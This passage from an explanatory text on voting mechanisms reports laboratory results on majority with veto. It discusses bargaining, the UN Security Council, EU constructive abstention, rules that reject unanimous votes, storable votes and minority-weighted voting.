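| Majority with veto | 12.7% (9.9%) | 13.3% (6.3%) |
| Unanimity | 38.3% (34.0%) | 10.0% (6.3%) |
| Simple majority | 12.3% (9.9%) | 29.3% (24.2%) |
| Majority with veto, relabelled | 36.3% (9.9%) | 15.7% (6.3%) |

When the signals were equally strong, groups using majority with veto made a third as many mistakes as groups using unanimity. Nearly all of the improvement came from choosing blue more often when it was right. When one red ball was decisive, the two rules did not differ by a statistically significant amount, as the theory predicts. Both did much better than simple majority in that case.

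People mostly used the three votes as the theory predicts. With equally strong signals, those who saw a red ball voted no 94.5% of the time and vetoed 2.3% of the time. When a red ball was decisive, they vetoed 84.4% of the time. Under unanimity with equally strong signals, those who saw a red ball blocked blue 47% of the time, twice the predicted rate. Individuals differed, however, with 31% always blocking blue after seeing a red ball and 41% never doing so.

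In the last row of the table, the rule was the same, but the buttons for yes, no and veto were labelled "blue", "abstain" and "red". With equally strong signals, people who saw a red ball vetoed 28% of the time, and those who saw a blue one 5% of the time. If nine people choose independently at these rates, at least one will veto a good action 68% of the time, compared with 9% under the original labels. A group that adopts the rule should therefore make "no" the obvious way to express doubt.

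The experiment shows that people with mild doubts can refrain from vetoing. Because everyone in it had the same interests, it doesn't show whether people with something to gain would veto only when action harmed them.

### Caution, bargaining and the number of vetoes

A member may also veto because she is more cautious than the others. Suppose the fifth scientist has a threshold of 0.9, her colleagues have thresholds of 0.5, and nobody is harmed. If the other four vote their signals, her best response is to vote no on a favourable signal and veto on an unfavourable one. Her colleagues can then infer from the absence of a veto that her signal was favourable. This gives a colleague with an unfavourable signal reason to vote yes, because when that colleague's vote decides the outcome, three of the five signals are favourable. A veto causes the same distortion under unanimity, but Bouton and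 colleagues report that majority with veto still does better than unanimity when members weigh the two errors differently.

Bargaining is a more serious problem. The model has no payments, but in practice a member who can veto may threaten to do so until the others pay her, just as under unanimity. The new rule gives members a better way to express doubt but adds no penalty for false claims of harm.

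Requiring two vetoes to block an action would weaken such threats and reduce accidental blocking. At the veto rates in the relabelled experiment, the chance that a group of nine blocks a good action would fall from 68% to 29%. But if an action harmed only one member, that member could no longer block it alone.

The number of vetoes needed to block an action should depend on how much a harmed member loses. By the earlier calculation of the best K under private values, one veto should be enough in a group of five if a harmed member loses more than four times what each of the others gains. If she loses between 1.5 and four times as much, blocking should take two. The group can choose this number separately from the number of yes votes it needs as evidence, which a K-majority rule doesn't allow. But if blocking takes two vetoes, unharmed members can no longer vote as if nobody is harmed, because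 their votes also matter when one colleague has vetoed. That colleague's missing yes vote isn't evidence that action is bad, so the group may need to require fewer yes votes.

### The UN Security Council

The UN Security Council gives a veto only to its five permanent members. Except on procedural matters, a resolution passes only if at least nine of the 15 members vote for it and no permanent member votes against it. By long-standing practice, a permanent member that abstains doesn't block the resolution. Abstaining therefore corresponds to a no vote in the model, because it withholds support without vetoing. Bouton and colleagues mention an intense debate in the Council's early years about permanent members being unable to dissent without vetoing.

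One permanent member can block a resolution, but it takes seven of the ten elected members to do so, so an elected member cannot by itself stop a resolution that would harm it. If all five permanent members abstain, nine elected members can pass a resolution by themselves.

The Council's labels resemble the ones that did badly in the laboratory, since a permanent member vetoes by voting against a resolution. Bouton and colleagues doubt that the labels mislead experienced diplomats. A greater concern is that permanent members can use their vetoes to bargain or to protect an ally.

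The European Union has moved towards a similar rule in which every member keeps its veto. The Treaty of Amsterdam (1997) introduced "constructive abstention" in foreign policy. A country that formally abstains doesn't block a decision unless more than a third of the members do the same. The country doesn't have to apply the decision but must accept that it commits the Union.

### Rejecting a unanimous vote

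Sometimes the person who needs protection has no vote, like a defendant facing a jury that is too ready to convict. A rule in the Talmud required a court to acquit a defendant in a death penalty case if the judges unanimously found him guilty. *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (Kattwinkel and Winter, 2026) shows that a rule of this kind can be the best choice for a lawmaker who is more cautious than the voters.

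Suppose a regulator with a threshold of 0.6 designs a rule for five scientists with thresholds of 0.2, whose signals are right 70% of the time. The regulator wants publication after three favourable signals, while the scientists want it after two. At K = 3, the vote of a scientist with an unfavourable signal decides the outcome when exactly two colleagues vote yes. If her colleagues vote according to their signals, those two votes mean two favourable signals, which is enough for her to want publication, so she has reason to vote yes.

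The regulator can discourage false yes votes by sometimes refusing to publish after a unanimous vote. If a scientist's four colleagues all have favourable signals, her false yes turns four votes into five and risks blocking a publication she wants. In this example, the best rule is to publish after three or four yes votes, but only 53% of the time after five. The risk is then just large enough to make honest voting worthwhile. With the two errors weighted by the regulator's threshold, the average loss is 0.097, compared with 0.127 under strategic voting at K = 3. It would be 0.082 if the scientists voted honestly at K = 3.

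Kattwinkel and Winter prove that some rule of this form is always best for the lawmaker in their model, even compared with consulting the members one by one. The rule leads to action only if the number of yes votes falls within a certain interval, and a lottery may decide at the interval's two ends. If the lawmaker is cautious enough, the best rule either does not depend on the votes or sometimes blocks action that fewer yes votes would have allowed.

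The lawmaker must be able to commit to such a rule, because after five honest yes votes everyone, including the regulator, would want to publish. The scientists must also be unable to coordinate, because if they could talk beforehand and found that all five signals were favourable, one of them could agree to vote no.

### Protecting minorities across several votes

Members can exaggerate their objections partly because they give up nothing by using a veto. Under *storable votes*, a system that the economist Alessandra Casella developed, members receive votes for a series of decisions and can save them for those they care about most. A member who uses extra votes to oppose one proposal has fewer left for other decisions.

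Suppose the five scientists will decide whether to publish two findings, and each has two votes to divide between the findings. Publishing the first would benefit three scientists by 1 each and harm the other two by 3 each. If the three supporters cast one vote on each finding and the two opponents cast both of theirs against the first, the opponents win by four votes to three and prevent a net loss of 3. They then have no votes left for the second finding. But if the supporters put all their votes on the first, they win by six to four, so storable votes don't guarantee protection as a veto does.

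In *A weighted mechanism for minority voting in sequential voting*, Biard, Diss and Larabi (2026) propose giving the losers of one vote more weight than the winners in the next. Losers keep a full vote, and each winner's vote counts for a fraction α. An earlier version, called minority voting, let only the losers take part in the second decision. Biard and colleagues think this could replace a tyranny of the majority with a tyranny of the minority.

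Their rule gives some members of the majority a reason to vote against their preferences. Suppose four of five members favour the first project and α is 0.6. If one supporter votes no, the project still passes by three votes to two, and she keeps her full vote for the second project. If everyone is equally likely to favour or oppose that project, her chance of getting her way on it rises from 69% to 75%. Biard and colleagues find an equilibrium in which just enough members of the majority vote honestly to win the first decision, while the rest vote with the minority. The first result is the same, but the members who really opposed the first project have less of an advantage in the second vote.

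A group can also protect a minority by adding a compromise. In Gersbach's *On Pendular Voting*, a randomly chosen group of citizens votes first on a proposal to change the status quo. Their vote determines whether a counterproposal is closer to or further from the status quo than the original proposal. All citizens then compare the three options in pairs by majority vote, and the middle option wins if there is a cycle. In the earlier cycle between full publication, partial publication and withholding, the scientists would therefore choose partial publication.

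When there are many options, a group can divide the veto power among its members. *k-ApprovalVeto* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2025) studies a family of voting rules for elections with several candidates. The rules range from one designed to produce the best result for voters as a whole to one that gives groups of voters the power to block candidates in proportion to their size. Under the latter, a small minority can rule out the few candidates it likes least but can't block every change.
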